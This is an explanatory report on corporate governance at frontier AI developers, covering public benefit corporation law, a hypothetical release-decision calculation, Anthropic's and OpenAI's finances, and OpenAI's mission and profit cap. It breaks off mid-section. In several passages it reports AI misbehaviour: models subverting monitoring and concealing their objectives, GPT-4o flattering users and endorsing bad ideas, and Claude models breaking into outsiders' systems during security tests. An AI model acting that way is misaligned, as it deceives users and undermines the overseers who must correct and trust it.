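# How AI companies govern the conflict between revenue from current models and the risks of superhuman AI

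## What the conflict is and the company law behind it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, earn their money from the models they sell today, and some of them warn that later models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both taken billions of dollars from investors who want a return, and both have promised that their AI will benefit humanity. Their corporate governance, the rules on who chooses a company's leaders and whose interests those leaders must serve, determines which aim takes priority when a company cannot pursue both.

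The conflict often arises over when to release a finished model. Selling it now brings in revenue sooner, while more testing delays that revenue but might reveal a danger. Anthropic faced this choice in 2022 with the first version of Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held the model back for roughly six months, partly because it was unsure how safe the model was and partly because it did not want to start a race. He thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and more than a hundred million people signed up within two months (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

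Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The figure comes from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. In it, the company also warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

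### From current products to superhuman AI

Superhuman AI means AI systems more capable than humans at most intellectual work. Developers use different terms for it. OpenAI's mission refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term whose definition has had legal consequences for the company. Amodei prefers "a country of geniuses in a data center", which he expects within a few years (Dwarkesh Podcast, *We are near the end of the exponential*).

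Developers expect such systems to grow out of the products they already sell, mainly because AI models now help to build their successors. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A developer's own staff thus use the coding model that customers rent to build the next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of this feedback, which is known as recursive self-improvement.

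Anthropic's commercial plans depend on the same feedback. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to complete the loop in which AI improves AI, and a claim that rivals will win if Anthropic fails. Yet CBS News reports that Anthropic also tells investors that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect, and that new models might arrive too fast for the company to evaluate. These statements call for some caution, since a company selling shares has a motive to describe its technology as momentous. But if the expectation that AI will improve AI is even roughly right, Anthropic's decisions about today's products will also affect the future systems it fears.

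### A release decision in numbers

A calculation with hypothetical figures shows why a company and the public can disagree about a release even when they agree about the danger.

Suppose a company can release a model now or after further tests. Releasing now earns the company an extra V, gives other people benefits worth B, and raises the probability of catastrophe by p. In a catastrophe, everyone else loses H, but the company can lose no more than its own worth, W, because the law limits shareholders' losses to what they invested.

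The company's expected gain from releasing now is V − pW, which is positive whenever p is below V/W. Society's expected gain, which includes the company's, is V + B − p(W + H). This is positive only when p is below (V + B)/(W + H).

Suppose V and B are $2 billion each, W is $1 trillion and H is $100 trillion. The company then gains from release if the probability is below 0.2% (1 in 500), but society gains only if it is below about 0.004% (1 in 25,000).

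| Added probability of catastrophe | Company's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +$1.99 billion | +$2.99 billion |
| 0.05% | +$1.5 billion | −$46.5 billion |
| 0.5% | −$3 billion | −$501 billion |

The conflict lies in the middle row. At 0.001% both sides favour release, and at 0.5% even a purely selfish company would wait.

These magnitudes are plausible. Anthropic's market value had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, so $2 billion is about eleven days of sales. The figure for H is roughly a year of the world's economic output, which is surely too low for human extinction.

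The two thresholds are equal only when B/V equals H/W, that is, when other people's share of the gain matches their share of the loss. In the illustration, others stand to lose a hundred times what the company can lose but gain only as much as the company does. B would have to reach $200 billion for the company's own calculation to lead to the socially right decision. Most products don't raise this problem because the harm they can do is small relative to the seller's assets, and a court can make the seller pay for it.

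The example leaves out a good deal, including reputation. An accident far short of catastrophe can drive customers away, which gives a company its own reasons to test. Legal liability also encourages care, but only up to a point, since a company that has lost W has nothing left to pay for H. Insurance might ordinarily cover part of what the company can't pay, but Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reports.

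If a competitor will sell a similar model next month, waiting removes less of the danger and costs the company more. Amodei says in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Fried and Reiter (2026) conclude in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that restraint at one or two companies will do society little good, because the others will rush to take whatever business those companies give up.

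People also forgo benefits during a delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A large enough B would raise society's threshold, and could in principle lift it above the company's. But B includes only the value of having this model some weeks sooner, which is much smaller than the value of AI as a whole.

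Finally, someone has to estimate the probability p. No existing test can distinguish 0.004% from 0.2%, so the decision depends on the judgement of people who often own shares in the company.

### Who owns, who votes and whom directors serve

A shareholder owns part of a company, and a share usually carries two kinds of rights. Economic rights entitle the holder to a portion of any dividends and of the proceeds if someone buys the company. Voting rights let the holder help elect the directors, who sit on the board and can appoint or dismiss the chief executive.

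In an ordinary start-up, investors have both a financial stake and a say in how the company is run. Fan and Nguyen describe how venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, take board seats along with preferred shares, which pay out before other shares. Through the board, they influence who runs the company, what it spends and whether it is sold. Investors who dislike a costly delay can therefore use that influence to oppose it.

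A company can also separate voting rights from financial rights. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold special shares with 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors through shares that carry almost no financial claim. Members of the public who buy Anthropic stock get a stake in the profits but almost no control over the company.

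Once directors are voted in, fiduciary duty, the legal duty of loyalty and care, governs what they must do. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both companies under Delaware law, like many large companies. In July 2026, Nathan Cook, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, restated the ordinary rule in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026). Directors must seek to maximise the company's long-term value for its stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end.

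In the illustration, the ordinary duty requires a board to compare V with pW, counting harm to outsiders only to the extent that it also hurts the company. The board still has room for caution, because the rule concerns long-term value and courts seldom second-guess an honest business judgement. It could lawfully hold back a model that threatened the company's future, but it could not openly sacrifice the shareholders' money for the sake of outsiders.

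The sale of Twitter to Elon Musk in 2022 shows how the duty can constrain directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that even directors who thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate would have breached their duty by refusing his offer, because it far exceeded what their advisers thought the company was worth.

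Two other legal forms avoid this duty by having no profit-seeking owners. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not pay out its surplus to insiders. Its directors must serve its stated mission, and state officials supervise them. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still controls its business.

In a normal trust, trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, who can sue them. Trustees of a purpose trust, such as Anthropic's, serve an aim instead, so the founding documents have to give somebody else the power to enforce it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust, explains that this power belongs to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough.

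### The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's business both take a form that lies between the ordinary company and the nonprofit. A public benefit corporation (PBC) has shareholders and may make them rich, but its directors have a wider duty. Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, those who manage it must balance three things:

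- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit that the company names in its certificate of incorporation, its founding charter.

Morley and colleagues quote Anthropic's named benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors of such a company may weigh B and H alongside V and W, but the statute sets no weights. A board that gave H its full value and a board that gave it a small fraction of that value could both claim to have balanced them.

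Enforcement is weak, and only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance. Under section 367, those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. In a listed company worth $1.3 trillion, 2% would cost $26 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies. A campaigner with $2 million to invest could now buy enough shares to sue Anthropic, and so could an investor who thinks the company is too careful.

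People outside the company have no such right. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit or on how the company's conduct affects them. Someone injured by an AI system can still bring an ordinary claim for damages, but cannot sue on the ground that the board struck the wrong balance. In the illustration, the people who stand to lose H depend on shareholders to sue over that balance.

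If shareholders do sue, directors can rely on a legal safe harbour, which treats them as having done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company does not by itself make a director interested, so a director who would profit from an early release can usually still claim the protection.

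Reporting also adds little discipline. A PBC must tell its stockholders at least every two years how well it has promoted its public benefit, but the board chooses the objectives and measures, and the company need not publish the report unless its own rules require it.

Courts have said very little about this. Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, but *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, reports that the first decision on the duties of a PBC's directors came only on 29 July 2026, in the *Drakes Landing* case. The law firm Weil estimates that by then nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs had listed their shares or planned to.

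The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and urgently needed cash. Two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would also convert the company's existing debt to them into shares, at a small fraction of the price investors had paid in 2021. Their holding would rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. Owners of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote. A committee of independent directors approved the deal without one, and some of the shareholders sued.

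In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because seeking only the highest price would contradict their duty to balance. He left open whether courts should examine such sales more strictly than other decisions. The safe harbour was enough to defeat the suit. The plaintiffs conceded that the committee was disinterested and complained only that it had not searched hard enough for a better deal, which concerns just one of the three interests. Cook equated the test of sound judgement with corporate waste, so a decision fails it only if the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives.

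Simmerman and colleagues conclude that an informed and disinterested PBC board with a rational purpose should have significant protection. Their firm advised Anthropic on its trust, so they have some stake in the matter, but their reading seems right. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* wanted more money. The same safe harbour would also protect a board accused of giving the public too little, though no Delaware court has yet ruled on such a complaint. A PBC board may therefore delay a lucrative model at its shareholders' expense, and it would be nearly as safe from suit if it released the model early.

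### Competing answers

The law leaves the choice so open that the dispute is largely about who should make it and under what pressures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company that leads the market can draw its rivals towards safer practice, so that commercial success serves safety. OpenAI's early answer was to cap investors' profits, on the theory that limited returns give them less reason to push for recklessness. Fried and Reiter doubt arrangements that rely on "mission guardians", people who are not chosen by investors and may put the mission above profit, because these guardians may give in to financial pressure or, since they answer to nobody, harm both investors and the mission. Since 2025 OpenAI has relied on a board whose members must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and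 security. Anthropic relies on trustees with no financial stake, who elect most of its directors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry should not police itself, which would leave the final decision to governments.

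## The case that selling current models makes later ones safer

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that a developer can make superhuman AI safer by selling the weaker models that come before it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that the most serious problems may appear only in very capable models, so people who want to solve them need such models to work on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put more weight on release, arguing in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that people and institutions will adapt better to a series of gradually stronger systems than to the sudden arrival of a very powerful one.

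Between them, the two companies rely on five claims:

- Safety research needs access to the most capable models.
- Only customers and investors will pay what those models cost.
- Releasing models step by step exposes failures while the harm they can do is still limited.
- Customers prefer models that behave reliably, so the market rewards safety work.
- A company that leads the market can influence its rivals and governments.

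Some of these claims are much easier to test than others. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before listing its shares, so anyone can now check who pays for its research, but nobody can observe how its rivals would have behaved if the company had never existed.

### Who pays for frontier research

The claim that safety researchers need frontier models has good support. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has documented cases of models that "manipulate or subvert" monitoring, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Researchers can't study that behaviour in a model too weak to attempt it. But they only need access to a capable model, which an outside evaluator could have without building or selling one. Sales matter to this research because capable models are expensive to train.

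Until recently, investors bore almost all of that cost. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept about 2% of its $1.16 billion revenue after paying to serve customers, market its products and reward the partners who resell them. That left about $23 million to put towards computing for training, research and internal use, which cost at least $1.2 billion. A year later it kept 66% of $16.3 billion, or nearly $11 billion, while computing for the same purposes cost at least $5.9 billion. These figures are estimated from the company's accounts, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Revenue from customers could now cover the computing for Anthropic's research, but not yet all of the company's other costs as well.

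Sales have kept growing since. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter. By the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year (Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica*). The company made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice. The much larger net loss of $104 billion over nine months is mostly an accounting effect. Investors hold notes that convert into shares, and when Anthropic's value rises, the company must record the increase in the notes' value as a loss.

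OpenAI earns less and loses far more. Expansión's *OpenAI no logra generar los ingresos que esperaba y enciende las alarmas* (2026) puts its third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion, and Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) puts its operating loss at $13.5 billion.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
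| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | about $81 billion (end of October) | $50 billion (end of November) |
| Reserves, end of September | $131.9 billion | more than $130 billion |
| Computing commitments | $900.9 billion, much of it running to 2045 | about $750 billion by the end of the decade |

The two companies may calculate annualised revenue differently, so that row permits only a rough comparison.

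### How cash frees a company and contracts bind it

If a company needs new money every few months, its investors can object to a costly delay by withholding it. Anthropic no longer has that problem. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that the company held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that in November it expected another $84.6 billion from its public offering and a private sale of shares to business partners. Together these come to about $216 billion, and the offering then raised more than planned. Losing an entire quarter's revenue would use up less than a tenth of Anthropic's reserves.

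Anthropic's contracts, however, put pressure on it to earn more. By 10 November it had committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due by September 2027. The previous version of the filing, from 2 November, listed commitments of $895.4 billion, of which about $447.5 billion was due before the end of 2030. Excluding the $70.7 billion, that averages roughly $116 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030, well above what Anthropic now earns.

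By a rough calculation, Anthropic would use nearly all its reserves to meet the contracts if its sales levelled off at $81 billion a year. In the first nine months of 2026, costs other than computing took about 31% of revenue, on an adjusted measure that excludes share-based pay. At that rate, Anthropic would have $56 billion a year left for computing, or about $238 billion by the end of 2030, when it will owe $447.5 billion, a shortfall of about $210 billion. If sales fell by 30% and stayed there, the money would run out early in 2030.

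Anthropic's commitments could prove lighter or heavier than the $895.4 billion total suggests. According to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, the company can end its agreement to rent computing power from SpaceX from 2027, on 90 days' notice. That agreement is worth up to $120.5 billion. Most of the rest looks firm. Reuters found that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of an earlier, smaller total or would owe it regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) points out that the $895.4 billion also leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion that the company may owe under contracts without a fixed price.

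Anthropic can afford to hold a model back for months, but not to stop growing for years. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) similarly argues that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending commitments. With commercial success, Anthropic has come to rely less on its investors and more on its customers.

OpenAI has less financial room. At its third-quarter rate of loss, $130 billion would last under ten quarters, and spending $750 billion evenly over four years would take almost $190 billion a year. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November, nearly 20% below its internal forecast, and that it recently reduced the size of a funding round. OpenAI therefore still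 needs investors' approval, while some of them are growing worried.

### Whether the money reaches safety research

Money spent on research does not necessarily go to safety. Anthropic's accounts group training, safety research and product improvement under research and development, so investors can't tell from them whether safety receives 2% or 20% of the research budget. Tom's Hardware reports that the company treats computing power as a single shared resource and does not disclose how much goes to training, research and customers.

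In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. This is only one case, but it shows why outsiders need to be able to check whether a company keeps such a promise.

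Even spending a large share of revenue on safety research might not be enough if sales also bring superhuman AI closer. Suppose it would arrive in T months if developers sold nothing, and sales bring it forward by m months. Safety researchers would then have to work T/(T − m) times as fast to get as much done before it arrives. If T is 60, they would need to do 25% more each month when m is 12, and twice as much when m is 30.

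The argument for selling current models to fund safety work assumes that money can replace time. If it can, selling looks attractive even if safety gets a modest part of the increase in research spending, since Anthropic's spending on research computing rose about fivefold in a year. More money lets a company run more experiments at once, but it does less to speed up research in which each step depends on the result of the last, or the development of laws and institutions, which takes years. People who think the main obstacles are of this slower kind have good reason to reject the argument, even if they accept Anthropic's figures.

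Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic will spend much on safety when doing so hurts the company. In his newsletter, thezvi, he reads the prospectus as Anthropic's attempt to sound as much like a normal company as possible by playing down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs. He also notes that Anthropic will not slow down alone, although it will let in outside evaluators.

Amodei had answered a similar charge from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin shortly before. He listed decisions that had required sacrifices from the company, including strict filtering of biological requests, a delay to its Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and its dispute with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz recounts this answer in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, though he suspects that other considerations forced several of them.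 The prospectus contains at least one similar admission, that the company delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

This reply only partly answers Mowshowitz's criticism. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic has given up revenue for safety. But new shareholders relied on the prospectus when they bought their shares, and if it understates what safety may cost them, they have more reason to complain when those costs arise.

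### Learning from release

Altman argued that gradual release lets a company see what goes wrong with one model, correct it and apply the lesson to the next, while the public and lawmakers learn what AI can do. He also thought it safer to start early, because unused computing power would build up during a long delay, and a sudden advance in software could then put all of it to use at once.

Releasing a model reveals failures that tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its evaluations and small user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. It also thought that training on users' approval ratings, an attempt to please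 customers, had probably contributed to the flattery.

Selling models also lets companies see who tries to misuse them, which laboratory tests cannot show. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

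These cases went fairly well because the failures were easy to see and the company could undo them. A model that hides its aims may be used for years without a visible fault, and some harms, such as the release of a pathogen, cannot be undone. A company must also draw the right lesson from a failure, and one with sales to protect will be tempted by the milder explanation. When Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. It later walked that letter back, according to Calvin's list of complaints.

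Altman's argument about unused computing power has become less convincing. Revenue has helped finance an enormous expansion of data centres, so a sudden advance in software could now use far more hardware than it could have in 2023.

### What Anthropic tells investors about AI that builds AI

Gradual release also requires enough time between models to find the faults in one before training the next. Anthropic warns investors that this time may shrink. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing that it may soon reach its own threshold of "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The company had not found that any current model crossed the threshold, but it admitted that it had not always noticed a significant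 acceleration immediately.

Models also do a growing part of the safety research. A misaligned model used inside the company, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could undermine that research. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). UA.News reports that the company does not expect to be able to safely let Claude build the next generations without meaningful human oversight.

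Lawyers draft such warnings partly to protect a company from disappointed shareholders, so readers can infer little from them about how likely management thinks a danger is. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. But the prospectus's admission about noticing acceleration late is too specific to be boilerplate. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly.

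If AI does speed up research this much, a company may be using several newer models internally by the time customers find the faults in an older one. The company would then learn the least from gradual release about its newest models, whose risks matter most.

### Customers, rivals and governments

Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs the same thing to avoid disaster (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)). The argument has some merit. A bank will not give its records to a model that invents figures. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September.

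Those sales don't show that customers were paying for safety, because Claude is also very capable. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and stalled after GPT-6.2 got a cooler reception. Some customers also want fewer limits on use. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

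Customers would pay for tests that protect their own businesses, but they have little reason to pay for tests that reduce H, the loss to everyone else in the previous section's release decision. A model that hides its aims would look reliable to them until it acted on those aims.

The evidence that a leading company can influence its rivals and government is weaker. Calvin quotes Anthropic as saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Several rivals have adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that this doesn't prove Anthropic caused them to, since every developer faces the same regulators. The Pentagon dispute shows that a leading company can fail to influence its own government.

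Commercial success appears to spur rivals. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding and office tools, and has pushed hard to sell such products to businesses. OpenAI would surely have competed in some way without Anthropic, so Anthropic's success explains only part of that effort.

Anthropic's payments to competitors are a more direct channel. Google and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and build competing models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic is also due to pay SpaceX, which develops AI models too, about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity Anthropic ordered (Hindustan Times, 2026). Google also owns shares in Anthropic. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported $10.7 billion of gains on its shareholdings in the third quarter of 2025,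 part of them from Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*.

It is uncertain how much Anthropic helps its rivals by renting chips from them. SpaceX can't use a chip to train its own model while Anthropic is renting it, and most of the rent may go on hardware and electricity. But the money helps competitors build data centres that they will still own when the contracts end. Nobody has measured the net effect, so the claim that Anthropic's sales make the whole industry safer remains a plausible guess.

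### Selling nothing before superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) took the opposite course. Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that the company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would insulate their work from short-term commercial pressure.

A company that doesn't sell its current models most obviously gives up money. SSI had raised about $3 billion by November 2025. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, that would buy about three months of computing for training, research and internal use. Sutskever argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that month that the gap in computing for research is smaller than it looks, because rivals need much of theirs to serve customers. Anthropic's accounts give this argument little support, since serving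 customers took at most 27% of its computing in that half-year.

SSI also gives up what it could learn from users. It can study the failures that other companies publish, but then it depends on them to sell models and be candid about what goes wrong. And if it builds a superintelligence in private, the public will first encounter its work when a mistake could do the most harm.

SSI still faces pressure from investors, who reportedly valued it at $32 billion in April 2025 and can profit only if it eventually sells something or someone buys their shares. Without revenue, SSI must go back to investors whenever its money runs low. They have little reason to rush a product launch between funding rounds, but at each round they could make a product a condition for more money. Rich competitors also exert pressure. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025, and when that failed, it hired Gross, then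 SSI's chief executive.

Sutskever has become less certain of the plan. He said on the podcast that he still saw merit in staying out of daily market competition, but that SSI might change course if superintelligence took longer than expected, or because people benefit from seeing powerful AI in use. He also said that releasing AI gradually had become more important to him, and that he expected even a company aiming straight for superintelligence to release it in stages.

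## The case for limiting investors' returns: OpenAI's mission and profit cap

Safe Superintelligence tries to avoid commercial pressure by selling nothing. When OpenAI first sought investors, in 2019, it instead limited how much they could ever receive. Any profit above the limit would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI reasoned that investors who can't gain from an extreme success have less reason to risk a catastrophe for it. In October 2025 it removed the limit and gave the nonprofit 26% of the company instead.

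### How the mission statement changed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its stated goal was to advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". American charities must describe their mission in a yearly tax return. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

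| Tax year | Main change in the description |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI will help the world build safe AI, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2018 | The promise to share plans and capabilities openly disappears |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build general-purpose AI and "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | The word "safely" appears: OpenAI will build AI "that safely benefits humanity" |
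| 2024 | One sentence remains: to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

OpenAI released the 2024 return in November 2025. Fortune (2026) reported concern that the company would now give safety less weight. It also said that "safely" had appeared in every earlier return, but Willison's comparison shows the word only in the returns for 2022 and 2023. The sentence that replaced the longer text had already appeared in the Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2018, so for years OpenAI gave the public a different version of its mission from the one it gave the tax authority.

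None of these edits by itself changed the duties of the nonprofit's directors, which come from its founding documents and charity law, not from its tax return. The description in the return still has some legal weight because, as Willison notes, the tax authority can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". This was only a principle at first, since humanity cannot sue a charity's directors. It gained contractual force a year later, when OpenAI created a company, OpenAI LP, to raise capital. In its announcement, *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) explained that every investor and employee signed an agreement that put the company's obligation to the Charter first, even if they lost their entire stake as a result.

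In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the one-sentence mission went into its certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had made this a condition of not opposing the change. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and three outside advocates, compares the new arrangement with the old one, under which the mission took priority over profit in all decisions. OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on matters of safety and security, but they can balance it against shareholders' interests on everything else.

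That change matters more than the loss of "safely". A decision about lobbying, for example, might greatly affect safety without counting as a safety decision. However, the company can now change its mission only with the nonprofit's written approval and 21 days' notice to the attorneys general.

### The promise to stop competing

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that such systems benefit everyone, and the Charter allows that somebody else might build them. In it, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The two would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

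The promise addresses the problem that a careful company faces when its rivals are close behind. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another and needs a year of extra tests to make its system safe. Running the tests would lose it the lead, but if the second developer drops out, the first can finish them and gain the second's staff and computers. In 2019 OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such a project even if its own investors received nothing.

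The promise is a weak commitment, however. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is value-aligned and how likely it is to succeed. The promise also applies only if the rival is ahead. When the leading developers are only a few months apart, each can believe that it will be first. OpenAI would then have no duty to stop competing just when competition is most dangerous.

It is also unclear how seriously OpenAI still takes the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats the mission and expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't mention stopping in favour of a rival, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI had abandoned the idea. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September and still included the promise, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

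The attorneys general made OpenAI Group adopt the Charter as the principles by which it pursues its mission, and a lawyer in the Delaware office called this one of the "key concessions". But the Charter isn't part of the certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be to bind the company legally. This may soon matter in practice, because Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

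### How the profit cap worked

Donations could not fund the AGI that OpenAI wanted to build. Donors had given it $137 million in cash, but in 2019 it estimated that AGI would cost about $10 billion, according to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI created OpenAI LP to try to raise that money without giving up control. The nonprofit managed the partnership, and investors and employees held claims on its profits.

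Each of those claims was capped at a multiple of the investment, which OpenAI agreed with each investor in advance. Any profits beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The multiple for the first round was 100, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. The round raised more than $100 million, so its investors could together receive more than $10 billion.

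OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples later, because the risk to investors would fall as its research advanced. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019, was not part of the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. An online post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, reports that by 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", apparently for new investments.

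The same post cites 2023 reports, which OpenAI never confirmed, that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate a cap grows about sixfold in ten years, so an investor limited to eight times the original investment could receive almost fifty times that investment by 2035.

OpenAI also warned in its investment documents that it would be wise to view money put into the company "in the spirit of a donation". It said that investors might lose all of it, and that nobody could say what role money would play once AGI existed. The warning was odd for an investment that could return a hundred times its cost, but investors who had accepted it would find it harder to complain if the board later sacrificed their profits to the mission.

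### What the cap did to incentives

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman justified the cap as a way to share the benefits of AGI with society and to remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" by releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

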